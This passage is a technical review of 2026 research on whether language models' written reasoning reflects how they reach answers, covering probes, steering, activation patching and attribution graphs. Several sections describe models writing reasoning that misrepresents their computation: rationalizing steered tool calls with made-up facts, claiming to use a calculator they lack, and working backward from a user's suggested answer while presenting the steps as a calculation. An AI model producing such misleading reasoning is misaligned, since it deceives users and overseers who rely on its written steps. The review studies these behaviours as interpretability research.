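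They then recorded the model's attention weights on 20 other problems with unaltered reasoning, and forced the model to use those weights while it read the altered text. It followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. In a control using weights recorded on altered text, the rate was 14.7%, so freezing attention doesn't by itself explain the higher rate. The model normally shifts its attention when a number doesn't fit, and without that shift it uses the number.

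| What the researchers changed | How often the model followed the changed number |
|---|---|
| The number in one place in the text | 21.1% |
| The same number in both places where it appears | 100% |
| One place, with attention frozen as on unaltered text | 73.3% |
| One place, with attention frozen as on altered text | 14.7% |
| One place, after subtracting a "doubt" direction at layer 12 | 56.6% |

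The second row is perhaps the most informative. In an ordinary run, the two copies of 511 always agree, and the model relies on them completely when they do. The basic test creates a contradiction that the model would rarely produce itself, and then measures how the model handles contradictions. The "doubt" direction in the last row comes from earlier work on what makes models backtrack. Kang and colleagues consider the result in that row inconclusive because the activations on altered text don't, on average, lie further along this direction.

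They also let the model continue writing after the change, and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In 10% it slipped in a step that led back to the right answer, and in 13.3% it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the right answer. In these last two groups, the model seems to be justifying an answer it got from another source. But it may behave differently when no one has tampered with its reasoning.

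The attention result holds best for the one step in the table. Other steps mostly moved in the same direction, but when the model restates the final sum, freezing attention lowered the rate under both conditions, possibly because this step draws on many sources. A smaller DeepSeek reasoning model behaved differently in the basic test, with almost every step either fully used or not used at all. Three-digit addition is also easy enough that a model may not need to write anything down.

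Still, the measured causal effect of one written step ranged from 15% to 100%, depending on the test. Published faithfulness rates based on a single kind of edit probably also depend partly on the edit chosen, and they may well be too low where the edit creates a contradiction. Attribution graphs have a related limitation because they treat the attention weights from one run as fixed. A graph of the unaltered sum could correctly show that the written 511 leads to 541 without showing that the model will attend to other tokens once the number is wrong.

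## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

In Kang and colleagues' addition experiment, the model sometimes reasoned with a wrong number and still gave the right sum, so it seems to have gotten the sum another way. If a model has its answer before it writes any reasoning, the written steps can't be how it got that answer. Several studies from 2026 looked for such cases by trying to read the final answer from a model's activations before the text revealed it. When this succeeds, researchers call it early commitment.

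This definition of commitment is weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word. Suppose a probe correctly predicts a model's final "yes" from the activations just before the model starts writing. The probe may have detected something in the question that usually goes with a yes, without the model having reached any answer. Or the model may have a leaning, meaning that its internal state favours yes but the reasoning could still change the answer. The model is committed in the ordinary sense only if its answer would stay the same whatever it wrote next.

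Let h be an activation from before the model writes its reasoning r, and let a be the final answer. A prediction requires P(a | h) to be high when averaged over the reasoning that the model normally writes. A leaning also requires that changing h changes the probability of a. A commitment requires P(a | h, r) to stay high even if someone replaces r with an argument for a different answer. Probes test for predictions and steering tests for leanings, but testing for a commitment requires changing the written reasoning.

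### Yes/no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small instruction-following models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of which had special training in reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a description of the order of some objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

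The researchers recorded the activation x at that last colon for 500 training questions. They sorted the questions by the answer the model went on to give and subtracted one average activation from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The score of a new question j is the cosine of the angle between its activation and this direction:

s_j = cos(x_j, w)

The result is an AUC, which is the chance that a question the model will answer with yes scores higher than one it will answer with no. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.99 and 1.00 for anachronisms and for social judgements, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction.

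Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. The probe must therefore have predicted most of the model's mistakes too, rather than just detecting the correct answer.

Logical deduction was also the task on which written reasoning raised accuracy most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while writing. But the pattern across tasks doesn't hold across models on this task. Gemma 2 9B gained most from writing, with accuracy rising from 65% to 90%, and had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. One possible reason is that a model that can't do a task answers partly at random, which no probe can predict.

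In two further tests, the researchers changed the written reasoning. Replacing it with "..." changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a slightly edited version that pointed to the opposite answer changed the answer to anachronism questions in 52% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. The answers to these questions were almost perfectly predictable, yet in every model they changed more often than the answers on any other task. By the definitions above, the models had a leaning but no commitment. The difference may seldom matter in normal use, because a model's own reasoning will rarely point away from its leaning.

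### Steering the answer and reading the excuse

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models along it at every token after the prompt, adding up to 20 times w to push towards yes and subtracting as much to push towards no. As a control, they steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. A large push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on yes/no questions will change its answer half the time. The share of answers changed by the control did level off at about 50%. Steering along w changed more answers than the control, most clearly in the two largest models, which were less affected by random pushes.

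A language model then judged the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. In some cases, a false premise supported the new answer. For example, a model steered towards "plausible" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 cases, the judge found only a false premise in 47, only an unsupported conclusion in 40, and both faults in 108. Text with both faults became more common as steering got stronger, so much of it probably reflects general damage from the steering.

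Cox and colleagues take the unsupported conclusions as a sign that the answer did not depend on the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that the steering was still on when the model wrote its answer, so it may have acted directly on the choice between yes and no. In the cases with false premises, by contrast, the steering changed the text, and the changed text may then have led to the answer in the ordinary way. Switching the steering off before the final sentence would help distinguish these possibilities. As it stands, the experiment shows that steering the model while it writes, along a direction found before it starts, can influence its answer.

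The result was much weaker in the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted its answers less well on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9, and steering changed barely more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning makes the answer depend more on the text, but the steering method may not suit this model. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many components. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left the same model out of the steering experiments in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they expected it to need a different technique.

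### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues did find strong steering effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the decision whether to call a tool such as a weather service, which AI agents make constantly. Their two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mix requests that need one of the available tools with requests that don't.

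Their probe estimates the probability of a tool call from the activation x as

p = σ(w·x), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Just before the first token of reasoning, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It fell once the model began to write, reached its lowest point about 5% of the way through, and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

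A probe could do well here without detecting any decision, because it could instead detect whether one of the tools fits the request, which is a property of the prompt that largely determines what the model should do. The steering results make it less likely that this fully explains the probe's success. The researchers again took the difference between the average activations for prompts that led to a tool call and those that didn't, and tested steering with it on 100 held-out prompts per condition. At the highest strength, steering towards a call made the model call a tool in 21% to 79% of the cases where it normally wouldn't have. Steering away from a call prevented 11% to 58% of calls. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true/false task changed no decisions.

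In one example, the user writes "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replies that it can't play music. Under steering, it noted that the tool was for adjusting volume, then wrote "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool. A reader would see a poor inference but could not tell that altered activations had caused it.

Such justifications were typical. Two language models judged how steering changed Qwen3-4B's reasoning on When2Call, and they agreed on the category in 58 cases where steering added a tool call. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied on made-up facts, default values or user wishes. In the other 5, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. Steering against a call more often produced hesitation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model would normally have searched at once. The steered model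 wrote almost three times as much, got stuck on whether the tool needed the name of the state, and asked the user for more details.

Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalization, which implies that the decision comes first and the reasons afterwards. The cases also fit another account, in which steering makes certain sentences more likely and those sentences then lead to the decision. One of the paper's results favours this second account: steering had less effect on Qwen3-4B when its reasoning was switched off. On When2Call, it prevented 18% of calls instead of 49%, and added calls in 29% of cases instead of 62%. If the reasoning text only justified a decision already made, removing it should have made little difference. The comparison is confounded, though, because the researchers steered at every token and the model produces many more tokens when it reasons. A better test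 would be to give the steered text to an unsteered model and see whether it makes the same decision.

### Probe against reader

These experiments read activations before the writing starts. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed the answer through the whole text in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It used four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

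At each stage of the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. First, they used a probe that read the activations up to that point. Second, they forced an answer by cutting the reasoning off, inserting a marker that closes it, and reading the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. Third, another language model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and named the option the first model seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

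Linear probes that read a single token's activation did only slightly better than guessing. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best one was right 31.9% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. The task was harder than probing for yes/no answers and tool calls, where each probe was trained for one fixed position, such as the colon at the end of the prompt. Here, the same probe had to work at any point in a long text. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model's answer is readable only at particular tokens, whose positions differ from text to text. An attention probe, which was right 88.0% of the time, can deal with this because it reads all the tokens so far and learns which ones to give weight to.

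A more powerful probe might be computing the answer itself. The researchers tried to rule this out by training an identical probe on random labels, and it scored only 28%. This is weak evidence, because no probe trained on random labels could do well on new questions. The forced answers are better evidence, because they involve no probe and gave much the same results.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were already quite accurate at the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize this by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rises over the text:

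gap = |Δprobe − Δmonitor|

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. With forced answers in place of the probe, it was 0.505 and 0.010. The difference between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged noticeably even on the hard questions.

The gap is an awkward measure because it compares slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe stayed 30 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout. The monitor was also told to output "N/A" unless the text showed a clear preference, which delays its answers, and at the very start it has no reasoning to work from. The MMLU-Redux result is good evidence that the answer was available before a reader could have found it, but it doesn't show that everything written in the meantime was irrelevant.

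Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers show the difference between a confident prediction by the probe and a commitment by the model. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% throughout, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence that rose to 90%. When the model began to discuss the difference between the two versions at step 38, the probe's answer changed. An error like this is consistent with the probe working properly, because the DeepSeek-R1 probes were well calibrated, and a well-calibrated probe's predictions at 90% confidence should be wrong about one time in ten.

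Stopping the reasoning early is closer to a test of commitment. On MMLU-Redux, ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the remaining text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right. The experiment doesn't show whether that text could have changed the answer, because omitting text is a much milder intervention than contradicting it.

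The answer was also harder to read early in the text for smaller models. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe was near chance at the start of the text from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and improved mainly in the second half. How early the answer can be read therefore depends on how hard the question is for the particular model.

### Turning points in the text

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", and Boppana and colleagues tested whether such phrases mark a real change. They had the monitor label a step as a turning point if it backtracked, announced a realization or reconsidered something earlier. They then selected the reasoning texts in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 texts qualified, and these had about half as many turning points per step as the rest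 (0.020 compared with 0.045). For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

A text with many turning points is therefore more likely to come from a question on which the model's internal answer is unsettled. The rates don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that roughly one turning point in seven came from a text in which the probe was confident throughout.

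The researchers could not match individual turning points to individual shifts either. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a 20-point change in the probe's leading answer as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B, phrases such as "wait" tended to come before the shift. The results also varied considerably with the length of the window. A "wait" is some evidence that the model has not settled on an answer, but not every "wait" can be paired with a change in the activations.

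### Measuring agreement at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, put a number on how often text and activations agree about whether the model has reached the answer. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. To read the activations they used the logit lens, which takes an activation from inside the model and converts it into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Let p_t be the probability this gives to the correct answer's token at step t, and let m_t be 1 if the correct answer has appeared in the text by then and 0 if not. For a text with T steps,

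agreement = (1/T) · (number of steps where p_t > 0.3 and m_t = 1, or p_t ≤ 0.3 and m_t = 0)

The average was 61.9%. The researchers also classified 168,302 mismatches by type and labeled 58.0% of them "confabulated" steps, which they describe as text written after the model has already settled on its answer.

Both figures depend heavily on the measure, which tracks only the correct answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer immediately and argues for it for twenty steps, p_t stays low, the correct answer never appears in the text, and all twenty steps count as agreement. Llama 3.1 8B got none of 40 sampled GPQA-Diamond questions right, yet its agreement on that benchmark was 78%. Li, Yang and colleagues found higher agreement on correctly answered questions in two models, so this flaw doesn't explain all of the results, but it makes those for low-scoring models hard to interpret.

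String matching also causes errors. A text that goes through four options in turn will contain the correct one before it reaches a conclusion, and the right number can appear in a calculation as an intermediate result.

The logit lens tends to pick up the token the model is about to write rather than an answer it has already worked out. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum of an expression. At the step where it derived the bound of 16, p_t was 0.00. It reached 1.00 only at the next step, which just stated that the minimum was 16.

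The 58% figure is also a doubtful measure of how many mismatches come after a commitment. A step counts as confabulated if there is a mismatch and p_t changes by less than 0.02. The definition doesn't require p_t to be high, so a step would qualify even if p_t stayed close to zero and the text already contained the answer. The researchers checked 1,704 of the roughly 100,000 confabulated steps and found an average p_t of 0.85, with no change of answer during any of the steps checked. But the paper estimates that 85% of all confabulated steps came from texts in which the internal answer did not precede the written one by two or more steps.

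Some of the results by model also look more like artefacts than evidence about reasoning. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, agreement was 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19% for Qwen2.5-14B and 90% for Qwen2.5-32B. A difference in how the models format their answers could easily produce the 14B model's low score.

Li, Yang and colleagues obtained better evidence by cutting the reasoning off and asking for an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut at a confabulated step than when they cut at a random step of the same text, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. Part of this advantage arises because they chose the confabulated step with the highest p_t, where a correct answer was most likely anyway. On GPQA-Diamond and the competition mathematics of MATH-500, accuracy at the confabulated step and at the nearby steps differed by less than one point.

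They also subtracted the answer's direction from the activations to try to show that it is causal. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B on 20 problems from the planning benchmark ProsQA, this switched 55% of the answers between right and wrong. However, they subtracted up to ten times the amount present and reported the strength with the largest effect on the answer's probability. Some outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word, so not all of the 55% can count as changed decisions.

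### Does the text keep up where reasoning helps most?

Boppana and colleagues found that the text and the internal answer moved together on hard questions, where a model has most to gain from reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues report the opposite across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The text and the internal answer agreed less where written reasoning raised accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42.

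That correlation depends on a single benchmark, ProsQA, which involves finding a path through a network of invented categories. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models almost never solved ProsQA problems without reasoning and solved over 94% with it, while agreement was below 37% for all nine. Li, Yang and colleagues see this as the clearest case of useful reasoning that reveals little about when the answer formed. But if the models had the answer within the first few steps, it is strange that they could hardly ever give it when asked directly. Agreement on ProsQA also wasn't low for every model. It was 93% for Gemma 3 12B, a tenth model that the researchers tested separately, but only 18% for the larger Gemma 3 27B.

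The two studies also measure different things. Boppana and colleagues predict the model's own choice, right or wrong, and use a monitor to detect signs that the text favours an option. On GPQA-Diamond, the one benchmark the studies share, Li, Yang and colleagues found fairly high agreement (70% to 81%), though wrong answers may have inflated it. Of the two claims, the better supported is therefore that the text lags less behind the model's internal choice on hard questions. The evidence for it still comes mainly from one model, because GPT-OSS-120B showed the pattern only in part.

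### Answers that form during the writing

The clearest evidence against early commitment comes from arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Worked examples in the prompt taught the models to write out each step, first B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, which picks the most likely digit:

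predicted digit = argmax(W h + b)

They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others with no sums in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at any point in the prompt identified the final answer in only 17% to 36% of cases, depending on the type of problem, compared with about 10% for guessing. Once the model had begun to write, the best probe was right in 95% to 100% of cases. Eight other models showed the same pattern on the type of problem in the example.

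The models did some of the computation before writing. In problems like the example, a probe could read B, which takes one addition, about half the time before Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything. It could read A, which depends on B, only 18% of the time. When a problem included an unneeded variable, that variable's value stayed hard to read throughout.

Kudo and colleagues also copied activations between runs on different problems. Once the reasoning was complete, replacing the activations at the written steps changed the final answer, but replacing those at the original problem did not. The model therefore reached its answer through the written steps. Because the patching replaced the activations but not the words, this includes any information the activations held beyond the words.

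The paper calls such reasoning faithful because the answer depends on it. The test setup makes this dependence more likely, since the problems need several operations that build on one another and the prompt prescribes the steps. Still, the findings show that the answer is not always settled before the reasoning is written, which is consistent with the weak probe results on logical deduction.

### Changing course in a repeated game

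*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) looked at decisions with several parts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 30-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model was shown the last ten rounds but not which of five fixed strategies its opponent was using. Tit-for-tat copies the model's previous move, and grim trigger cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects.

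After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers stopped the text and asked the model, in multiple-choice form, who the opponent was and what it would play. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those at the end. The last column gives the median point in the text after which the model's estimate of the opponent stopped changing.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before and after | Probability of the best move, before and after | Estimate of the opponent settled |
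|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 0.34, 0.94 | 29% of the way |
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 0.27, 0.83 | 40% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 0.32, 0.87 | 67% |
| Grim trigger | 10%, 21% | 0.41, 0.88 | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 0.71, 0.35 | 88% |

Against an opponent that always defects, the model could name the opponent's strategy before writing anything but was still unlikely to choose the best reply. So a model can have some of the information it needs for a decision before it has reached that decision. The 91% may partly reflect a default guess, because the model almost never started out by naming the cooperative or the random opponent. Low scores at the end aren't always mistakes, because grim trigger looks exactly like constant cooperation until the model defects.

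The choice of move settled at a median of 98% of the way through the text. The decision probably forms earlier, since a small fluctuation near the end can delay the settling point. In one round against the always-cooperating opponent, the estimate of the opponent stabilized about halfway through. The probability of defecting rose sharply within about five sentences and then stayed high to the end.

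Tit-for-tat is the opponent against which reasoning made the model play worse. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong opponent, the model had the right one at some earlier point. In one of these rounds, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to 1 from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, so the model's internal answer would have looked settled to anyone reading it at sentence 60. The text then went back to a defection in round 3, and by sentence 75 the probability was almost zero.

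Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for concepts that were active inside the model but absent from its text. They used a method related to the logit lens that estimates how an activation in an earlier layer will affect what the model writes at later tokens. In one round against tit-for-tat, forms of the word "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before they appeared in the text. Across all games, the readout included words related to punishment in 56% to 74% of the segments of an average round, depending on the opponent. Such words come up easily in a game about cooperation and defection, and the readout lists 20 candidates at every token. The researchers haven't yet tested whether removing the concepts changes how the model plays, so their causal role is unknown.

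## Parallel computation described as a single sequence of steps

A probe can show when an answer becomes readable inside a model, but not how the model computed it. An attribution graph can sometimes show both. The best-known examples come from Lindsey and colleagues, whose study of Claude 3.5 Haiku covers the Dallas prompt, a sum, three chains of thought and a poem. In several of these cases, the model ran computations in parallel, or in a different order from the one its text gives.

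### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95. To work out what the features in the graph stood for, the researchers recorded each one's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of these problems, a feature for "the sum ends in 5" appears as evenly spaced diagonal stripes, and a feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as one broad diagonal band.

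The graph has two main pathways. One estimates the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other pathway computes only the last digit, but exactly. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table and leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together the pathways promote 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

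The researchers then asked the model for 36+59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?", the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. A graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum.

The model wrote this explanation after giving its answer, so the explanation is not a chain of thought and could not have influenced the answer. If the model had written the same steps first, it might have used them, as the models in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic experiments did, and the description might have been accurate. The example shows that a model can calculate in one way and then describe the method taught in schools, but it is only indirect evidence about written reasoning.

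The explanation's step of adding the ones corresponds fairly well to the feature for 6 and 9. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1, and the graph has a rough estimate of the total instead of the explanation's exact sum of the tens. The explanation also puts the steps in sequence, while the two pathways run in parallel within one forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways on almost every prompt they examined. Such a computation isn't hard to put into words, though. "It's a bit over 90 and it ends in 5, so it's 95" would have been more accurate than the model's explanation without being longer.

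*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask a model "why did you say that?" usually want a justification rather than a trace of its mechanism. The reply meets that standard, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that 36+59 is 95. But the question here was how the model got the answer, and the reply describes actions in the past tense, so most readers would take it as a report of what happened.

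### The same sum in open models

These features belong to the substitute model, not to Haiku itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's own neurons do the same things, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer on 10,000 sums and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit. For every digit from 0 to 9, they found at least one neuron that separated the matching sums from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.9 (counting neurons that separate them in the opposite direction). They also found neurons for the tens digit.

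The last-digit features therefore aren't unique to Claude or an artifact of the dictionary. The replication doesn't cover the rough-size pathway, and the researchers didn't ask Llama to explain how it reached its answers.

Their results also show how easily a match with the text could be missed. The neuron that best identified sums ending in 1 had an AUC of 0.999, but its automatically generated label describes the word "and" before lists. Someone matching features to sentences by label would not connect it with "I added the ones".

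In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B divides the work differently, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. When they copied the units group's activations from 261+512 (which is 773) into 347+231, the model answered 573 instead of 578. Over 200 pairs of sums, copying a group's activations in this way changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 15% and 34%. The groups include on average 60% of the neurons in each layer studied, so they are not small, precise mechanisms.

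None of those sums involved a carry. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from a sum that did, the last digit usually changed without the tens digit going up by 1, so the model probably handles carries elsewhere. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, reports that activations for the same output digit form separate strands depending on the incoming carry. So models can represent carries. Haiku's graph doesn't show a carry, but the graphs leave a lot out, so this is weak evidence that Haiku didn't represent one.

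The two accounts of addition may overlap. One neuron in Llama's hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999, a range that could be described as either a rough size or an exact first digit. But if Llama does work digit by digit, the schoolbook explanation is more accurate for Llama than for Haiku, except for the order of the steps. Deciding which parts of that explanation are true would then require a different rule for each model.

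Within one model, the arithmetic features look more stable. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in three Llama 3 models, a shared circuit is necessary and sufficient for arithmetic whether the problem is in symbols, code or words. Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 also helps it complete academic citations. For volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, the feature helps predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. The feature does the same job in arithmetic and in citations, though a reader would not expect a citation to mention it.

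### Three chains of thought

Lindsey and colleagues also studied three mathematical problems in which the model wrote out steps before answering. In the first, it needed the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it finding the square root of 64, which matches its written step. To test this, the researchers varied an answer that the user suggested in the prompt. With every suggestion, the model computed the square root of 64 as 8 and ended with the correct answer, occasionally after some second-guessing.

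The second problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it didn't have one. The graph contained no features that suggested a real calculation, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model was guessing. They had no intervention to support this conclusion, and they acknowledge that the graph may omit something, such as a bias towards values near 1 and −1, where cosines are most common.

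In the third problem, the model had to compute the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and suggested 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it worked backwards from the suggested answer. Features for the suggested "4" and for "divide by 5" led to a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which led to a "say 8" feature. The "5" came partly from the prompt and partly from the model's own words about multiplying by 5.

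The researchers inhibited each group of features in turn. Inhibiting "4 / 5 → 0.8" or "say 8" made the model less likely to begin the number with an 8. Inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved its response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new suggestion.

These tests matter because a reader making a rough check of the written steps would find nothing wrong. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, and 0.8 times 5 is 4. The text is misleading because it presents 0.8 as a calculated cosine used to get 4, when the model had worked backward from 4 to get 0.8.

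Three prompts can show that such mismatches occur, but not how often. The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find in each case, and they call the backward-working example somewhat artificial. They also can't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because their graphs take attention as given. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, is not a reasoning model, so newer models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

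Later circuit studies do not fill this gap. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas, addition and antonym cases but not the chain-of-thought cases. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which shares an author with the original study, traced circuits in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It left out unfaithful chains of thought because these models struggle with such complex tasks. Among the circuit studies, the only feature-level evidence that a model works backwards from a hint therefore still comes from Haiku.

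### A rhyme chosen before the line

Haiku also worked backwards when writing poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features promoted the final word and, through features for comparisons, the earlier word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

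The causal feature for "rabbit" was active six words before the word appeared in the text. "Habit" was a real alternative but never appeared. This doesn't make the poem unfaithful, because a poem isn't meant to describe how it was written. But anyone testing a mapping between features and text would have to decide how long to wait for a feature to show up, since "rabbit" would count as unmentioned at the line break and as mentioned by the end of the line.

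Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their dictionary may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully repeat the Haiku experiment, because the model and its dictionary are proprietary. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues took the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token. When they added it at the last word of the first line, most models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. They conclude that planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

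However, steering at the last word of the first line provides only weak evidence of a plan. That word sets the rhyme, so altering its representation is much like replacing the word. A model with no plan could still attend to that word when it generates the rhyme. The line break is a better place to test, and steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from the words before the rhyme. They took second lines written under steering, removed the last word, and had the models complete them without seeing the first line. The models often produced the new rhyme, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. This may be true of only the last few words, since in Gemma 2 9B the attention heads that carry the rhyme mostly affect the text towards the end of the line.

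Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen3. Partway through the second line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and lead the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the words before it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. These models plan over shorter distances. When Qwen3-14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" lead it to write "an" rather than "a". When the researchers removed such features, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct.

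In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models tested in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. To test whether a model uses this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) ran a similar test on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The table compares their results with the original.

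| Model | Change made at the line break | Lines that took the new rhyme or word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Feature for a new word injected | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Ma and Rui) | Activation copied at the best layer | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B (Ma and Rui) | Activation copied, one layer at a time | Almost none |
| Gemma 2 2B (Jacopin) | Activations copied at every layer | 0.9%, against 0.3% with no change |

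The figure for Gemma 3 27B is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of poems whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Gemma still clearly differs from Qwen3 and Llama. The rhyme can be read at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma uses it there, while the other two continue to use the rhyming word itself.

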